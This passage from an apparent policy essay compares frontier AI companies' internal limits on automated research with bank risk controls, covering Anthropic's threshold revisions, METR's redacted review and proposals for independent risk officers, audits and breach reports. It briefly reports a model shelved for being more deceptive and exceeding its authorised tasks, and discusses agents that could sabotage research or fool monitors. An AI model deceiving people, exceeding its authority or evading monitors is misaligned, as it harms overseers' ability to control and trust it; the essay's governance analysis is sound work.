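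Anthropic's position changed over two weeks in successive versions of its filings for a public share offering. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded, with stated uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because the one on 9 November concerns a single model, while the one on 10 November concerns where the company's research is heading.

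### Was the measure fixed in advance?

The July revision took effect on the 8th, a week before the August report's assessment date for the company's models. A bank that redefined a risk measure a week before reporting on it would be questioned closely about the change.

Anthropic explained its reasons in the policy's public list of changes. Staff had asked whether the threshold would count as crossed if progress was steady or slowing, but much faster than it would have been without AI. Suppose good ideas become harder to find, so that progress without AI would fall to half its earlier pace, but AI makes up the difference. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided this should not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue.

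This is a reasonable way to define a self-improvement threshold, but it is a poor limit on internal risk. In the example, agents do a large share of the company's most sensitive work and could sabotage it whether or not progress is speeding up.

The revision was also more open than JPMorgan's change of model during a breach. Anthropic published the new wording, explained it and described the change in its August report. It called the April changes mostly clarifications but acknowledged that some were substantive. The revised threshold was still reachable, since Anthropic declared it met four months later. But Anthropic did not publish the August result under both the April and the July wording, as it could have. A parallel calculation of this kind would have exposed JPMorgan's error.

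A larger problem is that the policy refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities" without specifying an index, a baseline period or how to treat uncertainty. In its main analysis, METR used Anthropic's general capability index and estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Whoever chooses the analysis can therefore largely determine whether the limit has been breached.

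Whether Anthropic has met the threshold also depends on the baseline. If the fastest extended pace before AI helped much was 20% above the average in METR's baseline period, progress at twice the average is only 1.67 times the fastest pace, and Anthropic has not met the threshold. METR also noted that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

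A company could settle these questions beforehand by fixing the index, the baseline and a rule for uncertainty. For example, it might treat the threshold as crossed once the upper end of the 95% range passes 2. Under that rule, METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 would count as a breach, even though its central estimate of 1.9 is below the threshold. The rule would produce some false alarms, but it would remove the temptation to argue over the difference between 1.97 and 2.

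Even a well-specified measure of pace gives a late warning. Anthropic illustrates a doubling of pace with a baseline year in which computing power and the efficiency of the company's methods each triple, for a total gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal efficiency gains in one. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important in finding those gains. Progress in efficiency would then grow with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace of progress would take nine times as much effective labour. She thinks the real multiple is now about ten, because each new idea is harder to find than the last, though she calls this very uncertain.

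On those assumptions, agents would be doing several times as much work as the human researchers before the pace of progress doubled. A limit based on agents' permissions or on the share of their work that people review could take effect much earlier.

Allowing Anthropic to act on expectations partly makes up for the delay. The company wrote in its filing that much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators", since test scores start rising faster only after the research that caused the change. A threshold that covered only observed progress would probably still be open to dispute. The drawback of relying on expectations is that outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not describe them, and the company hasn't said which models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

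### Who judged the breach?

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed the threshold's new wording in July, and in August they judged that Anthropic was below the threshold. The board has to approve such wording changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have corrected the August statement without seeing the private report. METR saw it and deserves some of the credit for the clearer picture in November. So does Anthropic, which gave METR more access than it had expected. But Anthropic's redactions kept most of METR's strongest evidence from the public.

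Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. This argument is serious, because publishing a method that doubles the pace of AI research could create the very risk the threshold addresses, but a company can also use it whenever the evidence is embarrassing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but thinks Congress should subpoena the full version.

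### Did anything stop?

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to plans that include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic alignment assessments and better internal attacks on its own safeguards. Anthropic must also publish its progress, with review by at least one outside expert. It can do all of this while its agents keep working. After its November announcement, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

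In February, Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Three narrower promises remain. Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead in automating research. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures, and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. If the race is close and rivals are secretive,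 the three promises might never require a delay. That was roughly the situation in November, when OpenAI was also reporting that AI was accelerating its research.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He expected that Anthropic would mostly do what it thought was right. A plan a company will carry out has some advantage over a promise it will break under pressure, but a limit is supposed to help when managers' judgement is under strain. Anthropic gave up its promise nine months before it met the threshold for automated research.

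Anthropic later slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which came on top of the 14-day wait before new models do capabilities research. It also went further than some readers of Anthropic's October filing had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded that the company would admit outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did.

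The delay probably has little effect on the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic may start training in January with better methods than it would have had in November. The delay could still be worthwhile if it improves security, but it did not stop the internal use that the threshold concerns.

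OpenAI's clearest refusal in 2026 was its decision not to release a model to the public. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had abandoned the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The decision shows that a safety standard can stop a commercial launch. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

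It is unclear whether OpenAI's researchers also had to stop using GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's blocking alignment evaluation could in principle have kept the model out of internal work, but the decision OpenAI announced was about customers. An agent with the reported faults, deceiving people and exceeding its authority, can do more damage in a research cluster than in a public product. If the model failed the standard for release but passed the one for internal use, OpenAI was applying a looser limit to the riskier use. A company that shelves a model for misalignment should announce what its own staff may still do with it.

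### Remedies borrowed from banks

AI companies already have partial versions of most of the arrangements that banks use to enforce their limits:

| Remedy | Closest existing arrangement | Bank failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A risk officer independent of research | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer; OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022 |
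| Internal audit | Anthropic's internal reviews and yearly outside check of its procedures | JPMorgan used a faulty spreadsheet for months |
| A board that owns the limits | Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy; a committee of OpenAI's board oversees decisions | Lehman raised its limit as it took more risk |
| Outside reviewers with access | METR's work at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The head of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office reviewed her own unit |
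| Public reports of breaches | Anthropic's share filing | Credit Suisse let Archegos exceed its limits for eight months |

The "three lines of defence" model combines several of these. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) that AI companies adopt it. Research and product teams would manage the risks they create, specialist risk and compliance teams would advise and challenge them, and internal auditors would report to the board on whether the whole system worked. Schuett argues that this would reveal risks that nobody is responsible for and help directors oversee managers.

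The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, describes a similar division. A signatory can comply by having a board committee oversee systemic risk and making an executive who does not also run research or products responsible for monitoring it. It also needs an internal audit function or an equivalent. So the three companies have already accepted the principle, at least for models the code covers.

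At an AI company, one model can work in all three lines, a difficulty that banks did not face. Claude writes code at Anthropic, reviews the code and searches the company's logs for threats. Claude also reviewed the assessment of itself, and the August risk report includes Anthropic's summary of that review. Such a review may produce useful criticism, but copies of one model can share a flaw, so they shouldn't count as independent lines. Credit Suisse is also a warning against relying on the number of overseers, since seven units and committees were responsible for watching its risks. Somebody in the second line needs the authority to stop an agent's work without first persuading the head of research.

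### A risk officer and auditors with real independence

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has many of the powers of a bank's chief risk officer but less separation from the business. He approves decisions on models, interprets the policy, receives reports that staff have broken it and proposes changes to it. The policy neither requires him to be independent of research nor gives the board control over his appointment or pay. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, which the company's leaders may reject.

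An internal officer can see all the evidence without redactions, but faces commercial pressure. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making self-improving AI its core business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. An officer who enforced a strict limit on research agents would obstruct that plan. A founder in this position may have the standing to refuse the chief executive, which a junior risk manager at JPMorgan did not, but also has a large stake in the company's success.

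A stated limit would be more likely to hold if the board alone could appoint and dismiss the officer, and if the officer's pay did not depend on revenue or the share price. The officer should also be able to suspend an internal use at once, with the board deciding later whether to resume it. The studies of banks in the financial crisis modestly support these changes.

Internal auditors would check the officer's evidence. Anthropic regularly reviews how it is carrying out its policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside firm or expert to check whether it has followed the main procedures, but that annual review explicitly excludes substantive outcomes. A procedural reviewer could confirm that the company published its February report on time and surveyed its staff. An auditor with access to the survey data would also have noticed that one answer was missing, and might have discovered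 in less than eleven months that contractors were working without biological filters.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett adds that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warns that auditing slows work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on auditors being able to recognise bad risk management. The last problem is probably the hardest to fix, because few people can judge whether a monitor would catch a deceptive agent, and AI companies want to hire most of them for research. Auditors can still run many useful checks with ordinary skills, such as comparing the computing power that monitored agents use with the total.

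### A board that owns the limit

Anthropic's board must have approved the April and July revisions to the threshold, but it does not usually approve the judgement that the company is below the threshold. It learns of that judgement afterwards.

In April, the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. The Next Web reported that the Trust had not used this power for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least use it next time. METR did review two sections at Anthropic's invitation, but a review arranged by managers protects directors less than one the directors order themselves. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which also limits its independence.

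Directors responsible for the limit would approve the measure, the baseline and the response before the company approached it. They could also make late changes harder. Suppose a board sets a limit of 2 on acceleration and a warning level of 1.7. Once the figure passes 1.7, managers may still correct the measure, but for the next six months they must report results under both the old and new versions, and the stricter result counts. Under this rule, Anthropic could have clarified its threshold in July without leaving people to wonder whether the new wording affected the August finding. Lehman's directors would have found it harder to raise their limit just as the firm approached it.

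Commercial pressure affects directors too. At the end of October, Anthropic had about $800 billion in commitments for computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. A board that has approved spending on that scale has a reason to want the chips used. Setting the limit before signing the contracts would help, because the company could then negotiate terms that let it delay a training run.

### Outside reviewers and public reports

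METR has done the most to show what outside reviewers can add. After its pilot study of internal agents at four companies, METR reported that, apart from any exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted no other information important to METR's conclusions. The acceleration assessment at Anthropic examined one company's research in much more depth and was much more heavily redacted. Giving reviewers more access may make their reports less open, because they see more that the company has to hide from its competitors.

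Bot Mutiny lists several ways the November assessment depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic had also offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. None of this suggests that METR softened its findings, and it publicly contradicted the impression that Anthropic's August report gave. But a reviewer that has to be invited back is in a weaker position than a bank examiner, who can return without the bank's consent.

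Anthropic's policy sets better terms for a full external review than METR had in October, when Jurkovic and colleagues worked under a possible veto. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They get the private report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require, and publish their view of whether the public redactions are justified. The company must commission such a review when a significantly redacted report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic could argue that these terms don't apply yet, because it met the threshold on expectations and does not think Mythos 5.2 crosses it. Its plans for the threshold still include some outside review, so the next risk report, due by February 2027, should show which terms it chooses.

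Legal access would solve the problem of invitations, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone acts on what reviewers find. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could see its records but were slow to act, and Lehman's regulator knew the firm was over its limits. Reviewers also need to report to somebody who is obliged to respond within a fixed time.

The public can play part of that role if it learns of breaches promptly. Anthropic's announcement on 10 November was a form of breach report, but Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A reader had to find it by comparing three versions of a paragraph in a share prospectus. Companies are legally liable for misleading investors, which may explain why Anthropic was more forthcoming there about how close it was to the limit than in its August report.

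A breach report could be useful without revealing much that would help a rival. It could give the limit, the measured value with its range, the date, who made the decision and which work stopped. Telling competitors that the acceleration was 1.97 would not show them how to achieve it. The developer could redact the methods behind the figure, provided an outside reviewer with full access confirmed it.

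Mandatory reports would also give companies a reason to set loose limits that they never breach. A bank's supervisor can object to an overly generous limit, but nobody yet has that power over an AI developer's internal use. Publishing early warnings along with breaches would reduce the problem, because people would ask whether a company that never reported even a warning had limits too high to matter.
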